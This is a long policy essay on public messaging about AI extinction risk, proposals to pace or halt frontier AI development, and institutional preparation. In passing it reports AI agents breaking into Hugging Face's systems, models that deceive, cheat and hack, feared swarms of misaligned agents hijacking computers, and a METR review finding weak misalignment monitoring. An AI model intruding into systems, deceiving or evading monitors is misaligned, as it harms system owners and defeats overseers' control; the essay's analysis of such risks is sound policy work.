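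Whole articles have larger effects. In May 2024, researchers gave about 3,000 Americans a definition of AI, and some of them also read a mock news story of roughly 400 words. An alarming story lowered readers' expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, while a hopeful story raised them by 0.40. The alarming story changed policy views less, increasing support for federal regulation by 0.21 points. It also made readers more likely to say that science replaces old problems with new ones.

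The alarming story was about surveillance, serious errors and unfeeling robots, so we can't infer from it how people react to talk of extinction. The groups also weren't perfectly comparable, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The comparison group had no article to read, so its careless participants stayed in.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested how people respond to warnings of catastrophe. Ninety-seven Americans read excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and major harms from AI, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterward they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively. The evidence for this change was overwhelming, since their answers were about 147,000 times as likely if the reading had changed opinions as if it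 hadn't. Readers also lost confidence that testing can make AI safe. This result is less certain because the questions about testing changed after the reading, and the new questions may themselves have led to gloomier answers. The evidence was too weak to show whether readers' views changed on the possibility of people losing control of AI.

The catastrophe articles were a side test. In the main experiment, 718 other people read articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some articles made the software sound like a person and others avoided doing so, but the wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions. Critics of the pause letter complained that phrases like "powerful digital minds" mislead the public. Reading a few articles with such language in one sitting doesn't seem to mislead people much, though Hou and colleagues point out that years of it might.

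### Which warnings make people want to act

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. An advantage of forcing a choice over asking for ratings is that people can't call everything very important.

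Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but they came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for this: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the message test can't distinguish between them. Trippenbach and colleagues admit they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three applies to AI.

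A forced choice also only ranks messages; it doesn't show how many people each one would move. The test didn't measure whether people would act on a message, such as by signing something. Three messages are a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction, and one odd message can pull down a theme's average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health.

The focus groups give another reason to doubt the winning theme. People cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw threats to those jobs as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore win the test and still lead people to retrain instead of taking the political action the campaign wanted.

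The team included staff of the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and said it aimed to mobilize the public for regulation. Campaigners have good reason to want accurate results, since a message that doesn't work wastes their money. But this team had already made a case for emphasizing everyday harms before the test, and it describes the test as validating that case.

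The consultancy Engagious got a different result in the summer of 2026, when it ran dial tests with conservative and liberal men and women. In these tests, participants turn a dial to show their reaction while they listen. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds. In July, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, participants heard about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Most had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer struck them as science fiction.

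Engagious published neither the number of participants nor any scores. It also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like Hollywood, so the incident may not account for all of the improvement. Engagious itself described the optimistic script it tested for comparison as full of weak arguments, so beating it proves little. Still, the failure of the executives' warnings fits what AI Impacts found about expert opinion. Most people seem to find "the experts are worried" less persuasive than a description of something that happened.

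Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, including government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, campaigners who only want those policies may not need to persuade anyone that extinction is a risk.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Gebru and her coauthors made this objection to the pause letter in 2023, and *Nature* made it in an editorial the same year. According to the editorial, as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", and serious discussion should be about actual risks. The reasoning is that people can only worry so much, so a person who starts to worry about extinction will worry less about biased hiring software.

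In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Each group read five headlines with short introductions about catastrophe, present harms or benefits, except for a comparison group that read nothing. The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In every group, people rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe.

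Concern about present harms mostly did not change. In the first experiment, readers of the catastrophe headlines thought AI more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. The second experiment gave the objection some support, as these readers thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The third experiment, the largest, found no such drop. Their title is therefore a little too confident, but the experiments show no consistent sign of distraction. When Hoes announced the result on social media, she referred to "sci-fi doom", which *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* calls inappropriate. The phrase at least suggests that she wasn't trying to help the people who warn about extinction.

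These experiments test whether worrying about one risk makes readers worry less about another. The critics were also concerned about limited resources, such as front-page space, grant money and legislative time. A survey respondent can rate every risk nine out of ten, but a committee with one free afternoon must choose between a hearing on superintelligence and one on facial recognition. An experiment with five headlines can't show what the committee will do. Finding out would require tracking hearings and budgets over several years, and the results would be as hard to interpret as those for the open letters.

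The two concerns may reinforce each other even there, since mandatory testing, outside audits and liability would apply both to a chatbot that harms teenagers and to a system that might escape control. They compete more directly for budgets, because a testing institute that hires ten specialists in loss of control can't spend the same money on specialists in discrimination.

### What the fall of 2026 did to the findings

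Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had failed to mobilize the public. Searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low, and searches for "AI regulation" rose only when newspapers reported a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues thought much of the population might be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with a message about its own extinction.

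That claim now looks wrong, or at least far too strong. Coxon's thread was almost entirely about death, and it is hard to see how it could have spread so far if people instinctively turned away from such messages. Most people who saw the thread probably did nothing about it, though, so its reach doesn't show that it mobilized them.

Their broader principle, that concrete dangers move people more than abstract ones, has held up much better. Loss of control was abstract in 2025, but by August 2026 Engagious could describe a case of it with a named company and a named victim. On this reading, extinction messages came last partly because of the test's timing. Nobody has published a repeat of the test since the break-ins, so we don't know whether they would still come last. Messages about jobs and children may well still do best, since in September Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial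 Intelligence* (2026) found Americans much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

The finding that AI has low salience has also held up, which is more surprising. Americans now fear what AI might do to politics or the economy more than they fear climate change, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). But before the November midterms, voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the Iran war (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026), and an AP-NORC survey put living costs well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). The most widely read warning in the field's history came two months before the election and didn't make AI a leading issue. Polls may record part of the effect under other issues, since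 a voter who fears losing her job to AI will probably tell a pollster that she is worried about the economy.

The 2024 experiments are also dated because more people now know about the subject. The Harvard results suggest that people who know little about it change their views most, so an article that lowered expectations by 0.80 points in May 2024 might have less effect on readers who have since heard about the break-ins on the evening news.

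### Is it candid to pick the message that works?

Every speaker chooses what to mention first. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking may talk about breathing before life expectancy, because the patient notices his breathing every day. This is honest, since the doctor believes both points and will discuss either.

The strategy that Trippenbach and colleagues propose is harder to defend. Their paper is about reducing AI's most severe risks, including extinction. They recommend talking to the public about jobs and children, then using the resulting pressure to get testing, audits and liability rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They say this openly in the paper, but the parents they hope to reach won't read it. A researcher who is deeply worried about extinction but tells a parents' meeting only about chatbots violates the duty of candor.

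It would help to ask whether the parents would feel used if they found out. Suppose a mother signs a petition for safety testing because of the suicides, and later learns that the organizer was mainly concerned about superintelligence. She might not mind if the testing law protects her son. She would have good reason to be angry if the organizer had given up the rules on chatbots for teenagers to get stricter rules on training runs. The organizer could avoid the problem by saying at the start, "I also think this technology could kill us all, but you don't have to agree with me to sign this." Engagious' script comes closer to that, because it begins with present problems and then says that AI might threaten humanity. But Engagious describes the present problems as a way to gain credibility for the rest.

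Some of the advice is troubling even for a speaker who hides nothing. People judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that this leads people to think suicides linked to AI are more common than they may be, and then recommend such vivid stories "regardless of how common they may be". A speaker who follows that advice relies on the audience overestimating how often these suicides happen. Including the best available estimate with the story would be honest but probably less effective.

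In the AI Impacts test, estimates of the risk fell when people saw counterarguments and rose slightly when they didn't. People who warn about extinction could therefore raise more concern by leaving counterarguments out, but a researcher who knowingly omits a good objection to be more persuasive is campaigning. One commenter suggested following each counterargument with a reply, which is fairer and more informative than omitting it. If estimates still fell, the arguments for the risk may have been less convincing than their authors thought.

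Message testing is much easier to reconcile with candor when it measures how well people understand the message. For example, a researcher could test which of two explanations helps more people explain what alignment is, or what "a 5 percent chance" means, and then use the better one. Hardly any researchers seem to have run such a test.

### Fatalism

A warning might also be so persuasive that people give up. Someone who becomes convinced that AI will kill everyone, and that nobody can stop it, has no reason to vote differently or write to anyone. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is conditional, but a reader who assumes that somebody will build it is likely to take the title as a prediction.

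None of these experiments tested for fatalism directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed. At Harvard, the share who strongly agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 percent, so higher estimates of the risk didn't make that audience give up, at least judging by their answers. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, people who read about catastrophe seem to have lost some faith in safety testing. That could lead a person to demand a ban or to conclude that nothing will help, and the researchers didn't ask which. In the August dial tests, some liberals liked the proposed rules but doubted that companies would follow them or that officials could enforce them.

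The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm and explain how people can design AI to serve the public. The advice is based on interviews, focus groups and survey experiments with 8,255 Americans, according to the institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Most campaigners have far less evidence, but this research ended in August 2024 and was mainly about harms such as bias, which designers already know something about reducing. Telling people that designers can fix superhuman AI would be reassuring, but nobody knows whether it is true.

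Speakers shouldn't exaggerate their hope to keep an audience motivated. Few researchers would need to, since most think extinction is unlikely. They can truthfully say that the danger is serious and that what people do will affect it. An experiment could test whether saying so leads people to act. Half of a group would get a warning alone, and the other half would get the same warning with a specific request, such as to write to a senator about a bill, with the bill number and the senator's address. The experimenters would then count the letters from each half.

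## Plans to control the speed of AI development

In the fall of 2026, there were several competing plans for the speed of AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted companies to slow down under government supervision, but not stop. The physicist Anthony Aguirre wanted governments to halt the largest training runs, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had a bill that would ban superintelligence. Others wanted development to continue at full speed, with safeguards against specific dangers. Each plan depended on someone being able to tell how dangerous a model was and whether a company was following the rules.

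### What researchers asked for in 2024

*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, gave an early list of requirements. Governments would write strict rules in advance that took effect automatically as AI reached certain abilities and relaxed if progress slowed, so legislators wouldn't have to guess when human-level AI would arrive. Developers would also have to show that their plans kept the risk acceptable, as aircraft makers do, so a regulator could stop a model without first proving that it was dangerous.

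| What the 2024 article asked for | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least a third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use | No legal requirement; Anthropic is moving more staff to safety work |
| Incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers | Partly in force in California and the EU |
| Outside auditors with deep access from the start of development | Voluntary at Anthropic |
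| Evidence from developers that their plans keep risk acceptable | Some published risk reports, of disputed quality |
| Government power to license development and halt it | US officials have held back releases, but no US law requires a license to train a model |
| Security good enough to stop foreign governments from stealing models | Unfinished; Anthropic delayed a training run partly to improve it |
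| Rules that tighten automatically as AI improves | Extra duties in California and the EU for models trained with very large amounts of computation; rules tied to abilities are mostly company policies |

Much of the right-hand column is voluntary, and a company can drop a voluntary safeguard when it becomes too expensive.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei dismissed even a substantial slowdown as unworkable. In September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei called for one. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents could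 take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He still thinks the 2023 pause letter made little sense at the time, because researchers couldn't have used the extra months well. Studying the alignment of that year's models, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers have something to study. This also weakens LeCun's objection that nobody can design seatbelts for a car that doesn't exist, since rough versions of the AI systems in question now exist.

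In *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a supporter of the July petition by company employees argues that AI development should slow because society is already fragile and needs time to adapt, whether or not AI threatens anyone's life.

Amodei's September plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need their governments' help, because an agreement between competitors to hold back a product can break antitrust law. Third, democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, limited to what can be verified.

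On November 30 he added an outline for a law, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes the main parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. The company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a frontier model or use one internally.
2. Government testers, or outsiders they license, test the model and can block its release or further training.
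3. A model that reaches a set level of capability can't go further until its safety and security have improved to match.
4. After training a much more capable model, the company waits before using it to help build the next one.

Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. The wait works as a speed limit because it caps how many times a year AI can build on its own latest improvement. If the wait is $w$ days and the new model then needs $d$ days to help produce its successor, the number of generations in a year is at most

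$$\frac{365}{w+d}.$$

A 90-day wait between generations would allow at most about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait about 26. The rule would slow development only moderately while each generation takes many months, but very greatly if AI cut that time to a few days.

The cap limits the number of steps but not their size, so a company could still make one enormous leap. Somebody also has to decide which models count as much more capable, and a company could try to stay under the threshold by making many small improvements. Under Anthropic's version of the rule, staff may use a new model for safety and security work from the first day. Some of that work makes models more useful as well as safer, so the exception could become a loophole. Evaluators who can read internal messages and watch experiments might notice such tricks, so Amodei considers their access the key to verifying everything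 else.

He also considered slowing companies down by limiting the computing power they use for research. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), he prefers to block models that lack adequate safeguards, because this gives companies a reason to develop better ones. That is an advantage, but computing power is much easier to measure than the adequacy of a safeguard.

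### What Anthropic has done so far

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards.

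Olle Häggström, who writes the newsletter Crunch Time for Humanity, thinks 14 days is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Anthropic will lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while six of the longer waits that Amodei wants in law add up to 12 to 18 months. On these assumptions, the law might provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, but the voluntary waits would fall far short. Six generations is only a guess, though, and both sums assume that research stops during each wait.

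Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. Amodei's reason for continuing is that a leading company can pull the others toward safer practices. For example, recruits tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and those companies then take more interest in it. But he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that a company can set an example without leading. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that this admission leaves Anthropic with much less reason to stay in front. It does weaken Amodei's case. He could reply that nobody copies a company that has dropped out, but Anthropic could slow down a good deal without dropping out.

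The delay doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic with investors yet. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, since prices move for many reasons, and investors may have thought a six-week delay was too short to matter.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the industry shouldn't police itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A leading company does have an interest in rules that keep its rivals from catching up. Amodei's November outline partly answers this objection, because he suggests that Congress let a federal center decide when a pause is justified. Until Congress does so, Anthropic decides for itself which of its models advance the frontier, how long to wait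 and whether training resumes in January.

### Checking a company's assurances

Anthropic's embedded evaluators include METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. METR had done similar work before. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use internally.

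On October 20 METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

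An assurance that risk is low becomes outdated as models improve, and Anthropic's models are improving faster than they were a year ago. A minister who read in the summer that the risk was low could easily have concluded that Anthropic knew how to keep it low.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and they made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review is good evidence that inside access helps, because METR learned something that outsiders couldn't have and could still publish an unflattering verdict. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

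### Aguirre's limits on computing power

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that nobody could control a superintelligent machine, so people shouldn't build one. Aguirre, who helped found the Future of Life Institute, is most worried about systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He would still allow "Tool AI", meaning systems that lack at least one of the three, such as a program that predicts protein shapes very well but can do nothing else.

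His main instrument is a legal cap on computation. No one could train a model with more than $10^{27}$ operations, or run one at more than $10^{20}$ operations per second. The second cap is there because many copies of a model running at once can be dangerous even if each is within the training limit, like the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in *AI 2027*. About 100,000 of the H100 chips that were standard in 2024 would reach it. At that rate, a company would use up the whole training allowance in

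$$\frac{10^{27}}{10^{20}}=10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 116 days.

In Aguirre's example of how to introduce the caps, the US government first tells companies to stop any training run that would exceed them. It then requires companies to register large runs and obtain licenses. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips negotiate a treaty with similar limits, and an international agency oversees it. Eventually, chips that cannot run without permission enforce the limits.

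The Keep the Future Human website describes several features that such chips could have. One lets a chip connect only to others on an approved list, which prevents people from secretly assembling a supercomputer. Another produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of computation used in a training run. An inspector could then check a company's claims without trusting the company or seeing its secrets. This would be much better verification than Amodei's proposal offers, because his evaluators have to judge whether a safeguard is good enough. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips, so the industry would be easier to control in this way than most.

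But the millions of chips already in data centers don't have all these features, so inspectors would have to find and count them for years. A fixed cap also becomes weaker as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that now needs ten times the permitted computation would fit under the cap in just over two years. The regulator would have to keep lowering the cap against the wishes of every company that had invested in reaching the old one. The caps would also stop large harmless systems and miss a small dangerous one.

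Aguirre therefore adds other measures, which the Keep the Future Human website summarizes. One is strict liability for developers of the riskiest systems, who would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. Amodei wants companies to be liable only when they fail to take reasonable care, so a company that followed good practice and still lost control of a model might owe its victims nothing.

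### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, five days before Coxon's thread. The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligent AI, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. It would also direct the government to seek international agreements, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. MeriTalk reports that the agency would have cabinet rank.

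The ban covers much more than its title suggests, including human-level AI. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. The summary has a separate category for systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Reason* magazine complained in November that the bill would criminalize today's AI. That is a plausible reading of the first definition, since current models already match people at many mental tasks and nobody has said how many tasks count as a broad range.

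Both courts and companies would have trouble applying the definition. Developers often find out what a model can do only after training it, by which time they may have broken the law. The pause on advanced development would reduce this danger, but only until the agency has its rules in place. After that, the agency would need either a way to predict a model's abilities before training or a limit on something measurable, such as Aguirre's cap.

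The bill is also stricter than the 2025 superintelligence statement because it sets no conditions for lifting the ban, though a later Congress could repeal it.

When Sanders announced the bill, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) said it was unclear how much support the bill would get. Democrats have since won the midterms, but President Trump can veto what they pass. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress, according to *Reason*. That ban might win more votes, but it would have to define where ordinary help from AI ends and recursive self-improvement begins, since companies have used AI for years to write code and make their chips run more efficiently. Amodei's waiting period is one attempt to define that boundary.

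### The case against slowing down

People who want development to continue at full speed usually cite competition with China, the benefits of AI, and doubt about the danger. According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only the Americans slowed down by a year, they could lose their lead, and the first superhuman AI might belong to a government that cares less about safety or freedom.

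This is a strong argument against a long slowdown by one country, and a problem for Amodei, whose "extra year or two" is longer than the lead. He hopes to lengthen the lead by restricting China's access to chips, and supports three bills on the subject. But those restrictions may make China less willing to sign the agreement he also wants. The argument is much weaker against a six-week delay, and it doesn't apply to a treaty that China joins and others can verify. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* says international restraint would be much harder than domestic regulation, but warns against ruling it out, because political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. The United States and China have at least agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

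The argument from benefits is that delay also kills people. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, lost his father to a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year. A year's delay would then cost about 6 million lives. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay would save more lives than it cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than

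$$\frac{6\text{ million}}{8\text{ billion}}=0.075\%.$$

If the extinction risk is 5 percent, the median estimate in the 2023 survey, a year of alignment research could easily reduce it enough to justify a delay. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million can't agree, because even eliminating it would not reduce the risk by enough. The argument from benefits therefore depends heavily on the third argument, doubt about the danger, and on whether a delay would let a more careless developer build the technology first.

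Some of that doubt comes from people with a stake in the answer. According to Parekh, the heads of several AI companies agreed with Amodei within hours of his first essay, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, disagreed, and Washington called the idea a hoax. Huang's interest doesn't make him wrong, but skeptics have had a harder case to make since summer 2026, when agents from several companies got into real computer systems. They can still reasonably argue that the damage was small and that an agent that can break into a server is far from being able to kill everybody.

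Most people on this side still favor safeguards against particular dangers, such as biological weapons and hacking. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that developers test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and regular risk reports, and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator. That month Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Companies could otherwise develop AI as fast as they liked. The advantage of such rules over a general slowdown is that people keep the benefits of safe models, including AI that helps defend against attacks by other AI.

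### How the US government holds models back

The Trump administration's approach is closest to this last position. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, so that officials can look for dangerous abilities. The order explicitly does not require licenses, but that same month officials used export controls to suspend two Anthropic models until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

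So the government can already stop a release. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to publish information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what would lead it to block a model. Companies therefore can't prepare for the test, and the public can't check whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company.

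Access before release comes too late for dangers that arise during a company's own tests, as the Hugging Face break-in did. The framework would also need to cover training and internal use, as Amodei's proposed law would.

In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei notes that the accord encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

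### The Manchester Compact and a lawsuit

On November 30, the day of Amodei's second essay, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" to keep humans in control of AI. Britain will seek agreement on it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

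These would be useful foundations for any of the plans, since a slowdown that nobody can verify is unlikely to last. But the G20 works by consensus, which favors wording as uncontroversial as that of the Asilomar principles. A government could sign a promise of "human oversight" without changing anything. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so slow talks could delay rules that Britain could make on its own.

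On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

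Unlike the voluntary plans, a court order would bind the companies at once. But the judge would have to decide which models were too advanced and then supervise the companies, with no agency or agreed tests to help. The executives' warnings are also better evidence of what they believe than of how dangerous the models are. Believing that a product might one day be catastrophic doesn't show that selling it now is unfair.

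The suit could also make companies less candid. Amodei said that the industry had lied about AI's risks for too long, and a cautious lawyer would advise him not to say such things again. If the nonprofits win partly because executives admitted their fears, other executives will have a good reason to keep theirs private.

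## Plans to prepare work, institutions and research for the change

Most plans to slow or stop AI development aim to keep machines from escaping human control. Even if one of them succeeds and every AI system does what its owner tells it, an insurer could replace its claims department within a year, and a government could need far fewer clerks, soldiers and taxpayers. A smooth transition would require an income for people whose work has lost its value, a way for them to keep their influence, and institutions that can make good decisions much faster than they do now. How soon people need these things depends on how fast capable AI changes life outside the companies that build it, and researchers' estimates of that differ by decades.

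### A century of progress in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They count that decade from the point when AI systems together do as much research thinking as all human researchers, which they expect within 20 years and quite possibly within ten.

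When they wrote, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold each year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Companies could therefore each year run about 25 times (10 × 2.5) as many equally capable "AI researchers" as the year before. The number of human researchers grows by at most 4 percent a year.

To find out how much research a century in a decade would take, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard model from growth economics:

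$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=\alpha S^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of technology, $A$, and $S$ is the amount of research effort. The constant $\alpha$ sets how productive research is. They set $\lambda$ at 0.75, because people who work at the same time often duplicate each other's results, and $\beta$ at 2.4, because ideas get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones. Making progress ten times as fast overnight takes $10^{1/0.75}\approx 21.5$ times as much research. Keeping up that pace takes effort that grows by 40 percent a year instead of 4. Over ten years the total increase is

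$$21.5\times 1.4^{10}\approx 620.$$

They round this up to 1,000, then multiply by ten because laboratories can't speed up as much as thinking can.

| | Growth per year | Increase over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Human research today | 4% | 1.5 times |
| Needed for a century in a decade | 1.9-fold | 620 times |
| Needed after rounding up and allowing for slow experiments | 2.5-fold | 10,000 times |
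| AI research, cautious scenario | 5-fold | 10 million times |
| AI research, fast scenario | 25-fold | 100 trillion times |

They once give the cautious figure as ten billion, apparently by mistake, but even ten million is a thousand times what they need.

That margin depends on the assumption that extra thinking can largely make up for slow experiments. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a more pessimistic model, in which researchers run out of useful things to do in parallel. In that model, ten million times the effort makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find, and they concede that "the case no longer seems clear". They also point out that total progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while clinical trials slow medicine down. A decade with a century's progress in mathematics but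 only fifteen years' progress in medicine would not be what most people imagine by "a century of progress".

Even a partial speedup would strain institutions that run on fixed schedules. If history had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that with only 24 hours to decide, the Americans would have taken a course "filled with far more risks". The US drug regulator must announce its advisory meetings 15 days ahead, and at ten times the speed, 150 days' worth of change would happen in that time.

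Could people leave such problems to obedient superhuman AI? MacAskill and Moorhouse think not, because some of the problems will come before it does, and some solutions will no longer be available by then. Countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will lead, for example, but the eventual leader would have little reason to sign. Other preparations they want now include:

- spreading data centers and chip supplies across democratic countries
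- building AI tools that help officials negotiate and make decisions
- removing bureaucracy that would stop governments from using advanced AI
- starting on laws about resources in space and the rights of digital minds.

The decision tools would be worth having even if progress never sped up, while laws about mining asteroids are urgent only if the forecast is roughly right. The proposal to bring AI into government faster is the most contentious, because other researchers think people could lose their influence this way.

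### How people could lose influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why economies and states serve people fairly well. They think voting and shopping are part of the reason, and that a less visible part is that companies need workers and states need taxpayers. In the United States, labor has received around 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumers, who mostly spend what they earn, account for about 70 percent of spending.

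If AI does the work better and more cheaply than people, this dependence gradually weakens. A company that has people check every decision loses customers to one that doesn't. Employers pay social contributions and follow safety rules for human staff but not for software. Young people stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines more attractive to employers. As wages shrink, companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies that earn those profits can spend some of them on lobbying for policies that further this shift.

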